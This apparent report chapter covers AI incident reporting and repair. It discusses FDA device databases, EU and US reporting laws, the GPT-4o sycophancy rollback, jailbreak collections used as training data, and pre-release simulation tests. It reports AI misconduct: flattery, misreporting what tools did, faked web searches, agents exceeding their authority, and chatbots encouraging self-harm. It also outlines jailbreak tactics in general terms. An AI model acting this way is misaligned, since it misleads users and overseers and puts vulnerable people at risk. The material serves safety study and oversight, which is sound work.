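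From December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. From the same date, the act's rule that output must carry a machine-readable mark also applies to older generative systems. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers must build in safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. A company that installs abuse detection will have at least some of the records that xAI couldn't produce.

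*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still available in the EU on the day the ban took effect, according to an analysis by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. Together the sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too soon to judge enforcement, and the Commission had already asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to stop such tools spreading, but the October figures are a useful baseline for later counts. Researchers who repeat the count in spring will have to search for new sites as well as the original ten, since an operator can reopen under another name. Some users will also have switched to downloaded models, which visit counts don't include.

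Both laws may also leave out much of what Grok did. The EU ban covers images of "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activity. The Independent notes that Reuters never asked for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which the Take It Down Act could cover. An ordinary bikini picture would probably fall outside both laws, yet CCDH's count of three million included people in swimwear. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines to the ban until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the guidelines are final, a platform that wants comparable figures should record bikini edits separately from nudity, so that a change in the legal definition doesn't look like a change in abuse.

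## Collecting and interpreting incident reports

People often notice a failure before any software does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Engineers were watching those services closely, so the share that only a person could report is probably higher for harms in a ward or a school.

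### What a useful report contains

If a nurse reports only that "the sepsis AI missed a patient," investigators can't do much with it. They would need a report more like this invented example.

| Field | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| System and version | Product name, version 2, the hospital's alert threshold, date of the last update |
| Setting | Emergency department, night shift, scores visible to nurses |
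| What happened | The score stayed low for six hours, and the patient then went to intensive care |
| Severity | Serious but temporary harm |
| Evidence | Saved scores and inputs with their times, and the patient's chart |
| Dates | When the problem began, when staff noticed it and when it ended, each marked as known or estimated |

For a chatbot, the evidence would be the whole conversation and the model's name and version. The version matters especially for chatbots because a provider can replace the model overnight, and the investigator would then be testing a different one.

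Official incident forms collect different information. The European Commission's template identifies the product by its registration number and software version. The OECD's has more questions about how people were using the system and whether several systems were interacting. Sidhu and colleagues attribute the variation to disagreement about whether a report should explain an incident or just flag it for investigation.

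In the Commission's template, reporters first give only the likely cause and leave the root cause to a final report. That order seems right, because a nurse knows what happened at the bedside but rarely why the score was low, and people will guess if a form requires a cause. Even simple fields need definitions. For example, the "end date" of a deepfake incident could be the day the company fixed its generator or the day the last copy was removed, which might be months later.

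### Intake, duplicates, investigation and sharing

At intake, someone has to separate real incidents from unrelated complaints, rank them by severity, and save the evidence before it expires. The British X-ray monitoring service lost part of its data after 30 days, so an investigator who starts in week five may find that part gone.

The next step is to find duplicates, which can badly distort a count. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD's database of AI news for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

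Hospitals can also merge too many reports. If one software fault harms two patients, a hospital will undercount the patients if it merges the reports, but may miss the shared fault if it keeps them apart. It can avoid both errors by giving each event its own number and each suspected fault a separate number.

Investigators then try to reproduce the failure with the saved inputs, repeating the test several times if the system is a language model. They also need records of changes around the model, such as changes to staff permissions or the approval of a new setting. They should share their findings with the person who filed the report, who otherwise has little reason to file another, and with other organizations using the same product.

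### How the FDA's MAUDE database works

The largest collection of medical device reports is the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, known as MAUDE. Manufacturers and importers must report when they learn that one of their devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and they also report malfunctions. The FDA receives over two million reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of them, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, or five working days for certain high-risk events.

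Many reports arrive late or contain little information. MedTech Dive describes a study of about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Of these, 71% arrived on time, 9.1% took more than 180 days, and 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Over half of the late reports came from three companies and involved 13 devices.

Some manufacturers also bundle many events into one summary report. The FDA said it had ended its main program for this in 2019, but it continued to allow the practice through exemptions it never made public, according to a BMJ study described in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026). In 38% of the summary reports, the field for the device problem contained "insufficient information". Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

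In March 2026, the FDA launched a replacement for MAUDE, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the new system to offer automatic charts and device reports back to 1986, whereas MAUDE covers only the last decade (*Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026). The firm warns that outsiders may misread the data. A chart of reports per year, for example, is easy to mistake for a chart of harm per year. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* states that reports alone can't establish how often events occur, whether they are increasing, or which of two devices is safer.

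### Why MAUDE misses AI failures

A MAUDE report begins with someone suspecting the device. A nurse can see that a pump has stopped, but when software marks a scan as clear and the radiologist agrees, nobody suspects an error until a later scan shows the missed tumor. By then, the software's output may be hard to recover.

Drift is even harder to report. StarFish Medical, a device consultancy, says on its blog that MAUDE has no way to record AI-specific failures such as concept drift. The blog is weak evidence, but the claim makes sense. If a sepsis score slowly becomes less well calibrated, a thousand patients may each get a slightly wrong risk estimate, with no single event to put on the form. The system may not cover note-writing tools at all if they don't count as medical devices.

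*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, matched incident reports to the FDA's list of AI devices, which the agency says is incomplete. It found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025. At two million reports a year, that is roughly one in 7,000. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Reports may be rare because AI devices cause few problems or because users seldom recognize an AI error.

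### The sinus surgery reports and the companies' replies

The most serious cases in the investigation involve TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in roughly its first three years on the market, including one of an injury. In 2021, Acclarent, which marketed the system, announced the addition of machine learning. Over the next four years, the agency received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. In most of the injury reports, TruDi allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for an instrument inside the patient's head. Two patients had strokes after damage to an artery, and both have sued.

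Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and the injuries. Integra argues that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

Integra is right that these reports can't establish a cause. The yearly number of reports rose about ninefold, but the number of operations may have risen too, and the investigation doesn't give that figure. Several reports can describe one event, and lawsuits may lead people to file more. Still, a ninefold rise after a software change should prompt an investigation. Integra or the FDA could compare injuries per operation before and after the change, and check what the screen showed in each case.

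The replies about other devices are harder to assess. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems or "user confusion", said no patient was harmed, and declined to explain each case fully. But a confusing display can hide an abnormal rhythm from a doctor just as a bad algorithm can, so those reports still describe failures of the product in use.

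Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyzes prenatal ultrasounds, mislabeled parts of the fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report indicated no safety issue and that the FDA hadn't asked it to do anything. The lack of an FDA request is weak reassurance. Reuters also reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a key FDA unit had left since early 2025, though the government says its standards haven't changed.

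Recalls are firmer evidence than reports because someone has decided that a product needs correcting or removing. A study reported by Tuoi Tre News linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorization, about twice the figure for all devices authorized under similar rules. That suggests companies are releasing some AI devices before they are ready. The share of early recalls is also higher because the number of authorized AI devices has doubled since 2022, so many are too new to have had a late recall.

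### ECRI's reporting network and survey

In August 2026, the patient safety nonprofit ECRI opened its Problem Reporting Network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The network has taken reports about medical technology since 1972. It is free and confidential, and it also accepts reports of errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the person who filed it what they found. If they identify a risk, ECRI sends a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

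Unlike MAUDE, which is limited to medical devices, the network takes reports about any AI tool used in patient care, but it still depends on clinicians noticing errors. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the year before the survey, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% hadn't, and 35% were unsure. The unsure group matters most for a reporting network, because people who can't tell whether an output was wrong are unlikely to report it.

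In the same survey, 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. That is about 11 people, and in a random sample of this size the true share could be from about 5% to 15%. ECRI's announcement doesn't describe how ECRI chose the respondents. The figure also counts people who knew of at least one error, so it can't show how often AI tools make errors. Respondents had most often encountered AI scribes (37%), which are among the tools least likely to appear in MAUDE.

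On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Its chief executive had described the work two weeks earlier, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop a way to measure devices over time, but the chief executive gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. The AI reporting network had begun receiving reports by then.

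BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) describes an editorial on late reports in the FDA's MAUDE database. The editorial calls for active surveillance, which uses data from routine care instead of waiting for someone to report a problem. Hospital records also show how many patients a device was used on, which incident reports almost never do.

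### Databases of AI incidents in general

Outside medicine, most counts of AI incidents come from two public databases that rely heavily on the press. One of them, the AI Incident Database, takes submissions from volunteers, and human editors decide what to include. It accepts near misses as well as harms, and by 2026 it had 1,460 incidents. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, so its contents depend partly on what a small group of people read.

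The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news automatically and uses language models to sort it. It had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. It groups articles over a four-day window, so a lawsuit filed months after an injury can become a second incident. It also includes general articles about trends. It is larger than the AI Incident Database partly because it counts incidents more loosely. The monitor has more examples to search, but the AI Incident Database is better for reading about distinct cases.

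Neither is much use for finding out what is wrong with one particular product. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a different system for this, which they first set out in 2025. People affected by a specific AI system report their experiences, and an organization combines the reports over time and acts if they show a pattern it chose in advance. The organization could be the provider, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity.

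One hospital system collected clinicians' reports of an AI scribe's mistakes. Together, the reports could show that the scribe tended to make errors when a patient had to take medicine on a schedule. A doctor who corrected a single note would probably have considered the error unimportant.

Dai and colleagues contrast two older US systems. The consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but the researchers know of no enforcement action that came from the complaints as a whole. VAERS, the vaccine system, is used to find side effects that people report unusually often. Doctors had noticed heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the combined reports helped show that the added risk was mainly in younger men.

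Chatbot users already report faults informally on social media. In April 2025, enough people posted examples of GPT-4o's flattery that OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. But flattery is funny and easy to reproduce. A formal reporting system could catch faults that would not go viral, such as one that affects only people asking about kidney medicine.

Incident reporting systems can't measure how common a fault is, because some groups report more readily than others. Their usefulness also depends on who runs them. If the provider does, it can fix the model but may prefer to ignore the reports. A charity can publicize a problem but can't fix it.

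### Why press counts are not rates

The number of entries in a press-based database is the product of how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and what share of those harms gets recorded.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 5 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share recorded | 2% | 4% |
| Entries in the database | 20 | 60 |

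The number of entries triples even though the risk per use halves, so someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the technology was getting more dangerous. But 500 more people were harmed, which the risk per use alone does not show.

Incident databases usually record only a small share of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues list six hurdles an incident must clear to be included. Someone has to detect the harm, connect it to AI, record it and disclose it, and then the incident has to reach the database and be judged within its scope. If half of the incidents reaching each hurdle cleared it, the database would contain about one in 64. In practice, a shocking chatbot reply in English clears them easily, while harm from a credit model that quietly penalizes certain neighborhoods in a poorer country may clear none.

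### Separating more harm from more exposure

Mengesha and colleagues use methods from epidemiology to separate these effects. An analyst starts with a precise question specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, compares how fast each has grown, and either assigns the result to one of four classes or declares it unclassifiable.

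| Class | Exposure | Harm per exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Steady or rising | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Steady or falling |
| Concentrating | Falling | Steady or rising |
| Receding | Steady or falling | Falling |

They tried this on conversations in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm. They estimated 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number of conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The class is "mitigating" because the rate of these harmful conversations fell from 60% to 33%, even though their number increased by two-thirds.

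Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's figures. The analysis takes OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning and applies it to every month and every major chatbot, so the tripling of exposure reflects only growth in the number of users. The falling rate comes from OpenAI's grades of its models on deliberately difficult conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The direction is plausible, but the totals deserve little trust. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in their model, the probabilities were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

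The method does worse with deliberate harm because attackers don't disclose how many attempts they make. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams were both unclassifiable, which is a useful result because it identifies the missing data.

### Who must report what, and when

A few laws now require AI companies to report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues describe the main ones, which differ in whom they cover and what counts as an incident.

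| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
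| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Harm from a catastrophic risk; deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control; certain deception by a model against its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent |

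Article 72 of the EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to look for problems by collecting and analyzing data on how the systems perform after release. Measure 3.5 of the EU's code of practice calls for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to do the same. Neither specifies how to analyze the data.

An amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for some systems and August 2, 2028, for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which adopts California's definition of an incident, takes effect in 2027.

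These laws leave large gaps. The EU's definition omits near misses, so a hospital needn't report a dangerous error that a nurse caught in time. SB 53 covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but it ordinarily wouldn't cover a chatbot that encouraged one person's suicide. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, so researchers may have to keep relying on the press.

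### A test against real incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for evidence that such duties had been carried out in 480 cases from the AI Incident Database. They used software to search each case's public record for keywords connected to nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and NIST's voluntary risk framework. In 77.1% of the cases, they found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 calls for. Among the cases to which Article 73 would apply, they found no evidence of reporting in 82.9%.

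The study shows that the public usually can't tell whether anyone was monitoring the system. It doesn't show that 77.1% of companies broke the law, because the high-risk duties weren't in effect and many of the incidents happened outside the EU. Companies' confidential reports to regulators also rarely appear in the news. Mumtaz and colleagues excluded scams, impersonation and other malicious misuse from the sample, so the results don't cover most deepfakes.

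Only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%) were found through internal monitoring. Of those, 87.5% at least partly met the EU monitoring standard, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues call this their most consequential finding, but it is partly circular because they counted how an incident was found as one sign of compliance. A company that found its own problem was therefore likely to pass. The 5% figure also underestimates the share among all incidents, because a company that catches a fault early may fix it before a journalist hears of it.

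### Whether reporting should be mandatory

The argument for a legal duty to report incidents is that companies know far more about their products' failures than regulators do, and have little reason to volunteer that information if their competitors stay silent. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that regulators need this evidence to tell real harms from speculative ones. Some researchers cited by Sidhu and colleagues would go further and require reports of every incident and near miss, because harms that look trivial individually can be serious together.

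A broad reporting duty, however, costs money and can bury the serious cases. Gailmard and colleagues warn that vague or sweeping rules may discourage participation or fill the system with poor reports. MAUDE partly supports this, since decades of mandatory reporting have produced millions of records, many late or nearly empty. But if three manufacturers account for more than half of the late reports, much of that problem is weak enforcement against a few companies.

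Another objection is that a duty to report known problems can discourage organizations from looking for them. Owens and colleagues suspected that some hospitals already neglect monitoring for this reason. A reporting law therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor, and the EU pairs the two in Articles 72 and 73.

Gailmard and colleagues recommend mandatory reports for a narrow list of severe events and voluntary ones for everything else. That is the most sensible of these proposals, because an authority can realistically investigate every death but not every wrong answer. Near misses fit better in a confidential network like ECRI's, where a clinician can admit to nearly acting on a bad output. Lawmakers should also require companies to report how much people use each system. This would cost a provider almost nothing, and without it nobody could tell from even a complete list of deaths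 whether a product was becoming safer.

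## Turning findings into fixes and checking that they work

An incident report is useful only if someone fixes the fault and checks that the fix worked. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* argues that monitoring results must inform the requirements, training and tests for a system's next version. It describes making this feedback a formal routine as the next frontier in governing algorithms.

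### The repair loop

Suppose several users report that a chatbot recommends ordinary doses of a painkiller to people with kidney disease. The provider's staff could respond in eight steps:

1. Confirm the signal by rerunning the saved conversations, and check that a new detector or definition hasn't caused the rise.
2. Judge severity from the worst likely outcome, the number of people exposed, and whether the harm is reversible.
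3. Contain the problem with a warning, a block or a return to the previous version.
4. Find the cause.
5. Choose where to act: the model, the product, the workflow or the rules.
6. Test the fix on the original failures, on new cases like them, and on harmless cases that it might affect.
7. Release it to a small random share of users first.
8. Measure again with the same method as before.

Containment comes before diagnosis because a team can restore the previous version without knowing what is wrong with the current one. It should save the faulty version and its logs before doing so, or it may lose the evidence it needs for step 4. The order can also change with the stakes. Unlike an irritating tone, a possible overdose justifies a temporary block before anyone has confirmed the signal.

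| Where to act | Example | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Retrain it to ask about kidney disease before giving a dose | The fix applies in every product that uses the new model | It can take months and may change other behavior |
| Product | Rewrite the chatbot's standing instructions, add a filter or remove a button | Engineers can do it in hours and undo it as fast | It covers one product, and the model keeps its bad habit |
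| Workflow | Have a nurse check patients whose blood results are late | A hospital can do it without the vendor | It adds work, and staff may stop doing it |
| Rule | Ban an account, or prohibit a use by law | It can bind companies that wouldn't act alone | It is slow to make and needs enforcement |

It is often best to change the product quickly and then make a slower change to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an example involving agents that might overwrite a user's files. Earlier models relied on extra cautionary instructions, but OpenAI trained the caution into GPT-5.6 so that it could work more independently without them. A legal rule is most useful when a company profits from the harmful use, or when its competitors would serve the customers it turned away.

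### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company came to release the update despite these problems.

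The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of training, reward signals score the model's replies, and high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive.

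The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause it. A model that had learned to please raters would do well on such a test. Anthropic later found that users often approved of conversations that could distort their judgment, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

The public noticed quickly. Willison (2025), a software developer, highlighted a Reddit post in which ChatGPT called the poster's absurd business idea genius and suggested spending $30,000 on it. Dai and colleagues cite more frightening cases, in which the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories. Some users had written prompts designed to provoke a bad answer, so their posts couldn't show how often the fault occurred. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time,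 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare fault could affect many people.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a hacker claimed to have extracted both the old instructions, which included "match the user's vibe", and the new ones, which included "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that such an instruction might only teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

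OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would let doubts about a model's behavior block a launch even when the metrics looked good. The second change matters more because the tests should catch a repeat of this fault, but acting on a vague sense that something new is wrong requires a person with the authority to stop a launch.

In August, OpenAI addressed sycophancy through training. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), instructions are easy to change but have less effect, so the company scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

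The live result is more important, and its rough agreement with the test is encouraging. Both comparisons were with the most recent GPT-4o, so the improvement doesn't come simply from removing the faulty April version. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5. If a similar grader also checked the results, it would probably have missed any flattery that the training score had not captured.

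### Turning collected jailbreaks into training data

People who find jailbreaks also supply material for fixing them. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes an early attempt to use that material systematically. The researchers took two public collections of chatbot conversations and kept about 16,850 prompts that had drawn harmful replies from a lightly protected model. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the rest, and the researchers merged duplicates, leaving about 5,700 distinct groups of tactics in total. The tactics included putting a content warning before the harmful part and disguising the request as humor.

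The researchers combined these tactics into new attacks and built a training set of 262,000 prompts and replies. It contained plain harmful requests, harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics, and harmless requests that resembled each kind. The set needed the harmless requests because a model trained only on attacks may learn to refuse anything that looks like one, including innocent role-play. In the team's experiments, every part of the set helped the model refuse harmful requests without refusing too many harmless ones.

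Retraining a model takes time, so Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tried retraining a separate classifier that checks prompts before the model answers. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each, and trained the classifier on those imitations along with ordinary requests. The success rate of new attacks fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same strategies and more than 15 for modified versions. Filters that searched for telltale text patterns also worked well on the original strategies but much worse on the modified ones.

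The retrained classifier refused hardly any more harmless requests than before, but the test was rather easy. Its harmless requests came from the same public collection as those used in training, and the collection's creators had filtered out inappropriate material. The test would therefore contain few requests like a nurse's question about a toxin, which are the most likely to be wrongly refused. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the company could recognize a successful jailbreak afterward, which is often the hard part.

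By 2025, models resisted known jailbreaks well. On an OpenAI test that combined known jailbreaks with requests about nonviolent crime, GPT-5's reasoning model replied safely 99.5% of the time, up from 98.5% for its predecessor. But in the same period, experts at the UK AI Security Institute still found ways past the safeguards of every system they tested. Piet and colleagues' work on aging detectors also showed why regular retraining is needed.

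In 2026, OpenAI said that it reproduces each jailbreak people report, fixes it and tests again. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes keeping old jailbreaks as regression tests, which check that a past fault hasn't returned. Astra resisted them far better than earlier models did, but OpenAI chose the prompts because they were designed to defeat those earlier models, so the comparison favors Astra. Attacks by automated systems that OpenAI hadn't used in training are better evidence. These systems wrote half of the fixed test prompts, and in separate tests other such systems adapted their attacks over several messages. Astra improved against these attacks too, which suggests that it had learned more than how to resist specific known jailbreaks.

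### Tests built from real conversations

A regression test covers faults that someone has already found. In December 2025, three OpenAI researchers introduced "production evaluations", which look for other faults before release by testing models on material from real use. Williams and colleagues expanded this into the simulation method described earlier, in which an unreleased model writes the next reply in real conversations that users had with its predecessor.

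The researchers remove identifying details and use only conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve models. They leave out conversations from business customers and any with an attached file. They use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehavior and graders to count the known kinds. They then keep the graders' instructions unchanged so that they can repeat the same measurement after release.

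In its best result, the audit would have revealed calculator hacking (the faked web searches described earlier) before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This was a test in hindsight on one fairly common fault, so it doesn't show how well the audit finds rare ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

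Across the GPT-5 models, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, the forecast might have been 15 or 6.7. Here are two good forecasts and two bad ones from Williams and colleagues, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
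| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The first row shows the value of the method, because anyone who assumed no change would have missed a threefold rise. In the third row, the fault was forecast to halve but got worse.

The last row shows why it is risky to treat a repair as finished, since a behavior that a company has already worked on can get worse in a later model, even when it was forecast not to. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update that retrained ChatGPT to handle distress and emotional reliance better. By March, the rate for encouraging reliance was more than twice as high in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. These figures cover only OpenAI's reasoning models, whereas the October update changed the default model,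 so they don't show that the original fix failed.

Later work extended the method to coding agents, which may use software tools hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent, so another language model simulates the tools' responses. Researchers showed a judge model a real run and a simulated one and had it pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

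Outsiders can run a weaker version of these simulations by using public conversations from WildChat instead of recent private ones. This raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The simulations still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. An independent auditor could use them to decide what to investigate, but they are not accurate enough to certify a fix.

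OpenAI now publishes such forecasts in its system cards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted a 40% rise in prohibited sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of roughly 40% in poor mental-health responses. But it couldn't fairly check its previous forecasts, for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation. A company that improves its method should run the old and new versions side by side for one release so that it can still check its earlier forecasts.

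Developers can also turn incidents into tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after it misbehaved, and wrote new tests based on the failures. The company reports that improving the model's performance on those tests made it safer in real use. After another incident, involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would exceed their authority. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a good result, but real tasks are more varied than a test based on one incident.

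### Recalibrating, retraining or withdrawing a clinical model

A hospital whose sepsis score has drifted should check the data feed before retraining the model. If blood results have started arriving late, retraining would fit the model to a fault that the IT department could repair.

If the data are sound, recalibration is the smallest repair. With the straight-line fit described earlier, analysts estimate only two numbers, so they need far less data than for retraining. But recalibration normally leaves patients in the same order of predicted risk, so it can't restore a model's ability to rank them. In Kopanitsa's System A, it could have corrected the calibration slope but not the fall in AUROC.

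Retraining might recover some of that loss, because the model can learn new relationships between inputs and outcomes. But it needs many more patients with known outcomes, and it can make the model worse for a small group while improving average performance. Both repairs could also lower scores only because past alerts led to treatment that worked, as described earlier for retraining.

Withdrawing an alert is right when it is doing harm, or when no repair will be ready in time. Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts in April 2020 shows that a hospital can do this quickly. Staff need to know what replaces the alert, especially if they depend on it. If the model fails only on some wards, the hospital can switch it off there and keep it elsewhere.

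Before changing versions, the hospital can run the repaired model silently beside the old one. If the two agree on 970 of 1,000 patients, clinicians can read the charts of the other 30, whose care would change. The hospital should also count the alerts the new version would send. In the earlier calibration example, correcting the scale would move patients with a displayed risk of 7 to 10% over the alert threshold, and the ward would need enough staff to respond to the added alerts.

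For a regulated device, the manufacturer may need the FDA's permission before it changes the model. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan, under which the manufacturer can make specified future changes without a new application. Under the FDA's guidance, finalized for AI devices in December 2024, the plan should describe each planned change, include a protocol for making and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks.

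A plan for a sepsis product might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model every year on data from new patients. The protocol could require the new version to catch at least as many septic patients as the old one, with no more alerts, on records not used to train either version. If the new version failed, the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan. Extending the product from adults to children would change its intended use and normally need a new application.

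The plan's main advantage is that the manufacturer has to set the pass mark before it sees the results. But the plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and someone still has to notice when the model needs changing. A version that passes on average can also fail at a particular hospital, so local checks are still needed.

### Checking whether the harm really fell

After a fix, a team usually compares the number of flags before and after. Suppose a detector flagged 30 conversations in a random sample of 10,000 before the fix and 15 in another 10,000 afterward. For rare events in samples of equal size, a quick test divides the difference by the square root of the total:

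z = (30 − 15) / √(30 + 15) ≈ 2.2

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40, so the fall in flags is probably real, but it could be anywhere from about 7% to 73%. With samples of 10,000 conversations, the test would reach the usual cutoff of 1.96 only about six times in ten, even if a fix really halved the rate. About 16,000 conversations in each sample would raise that to eight in ten.

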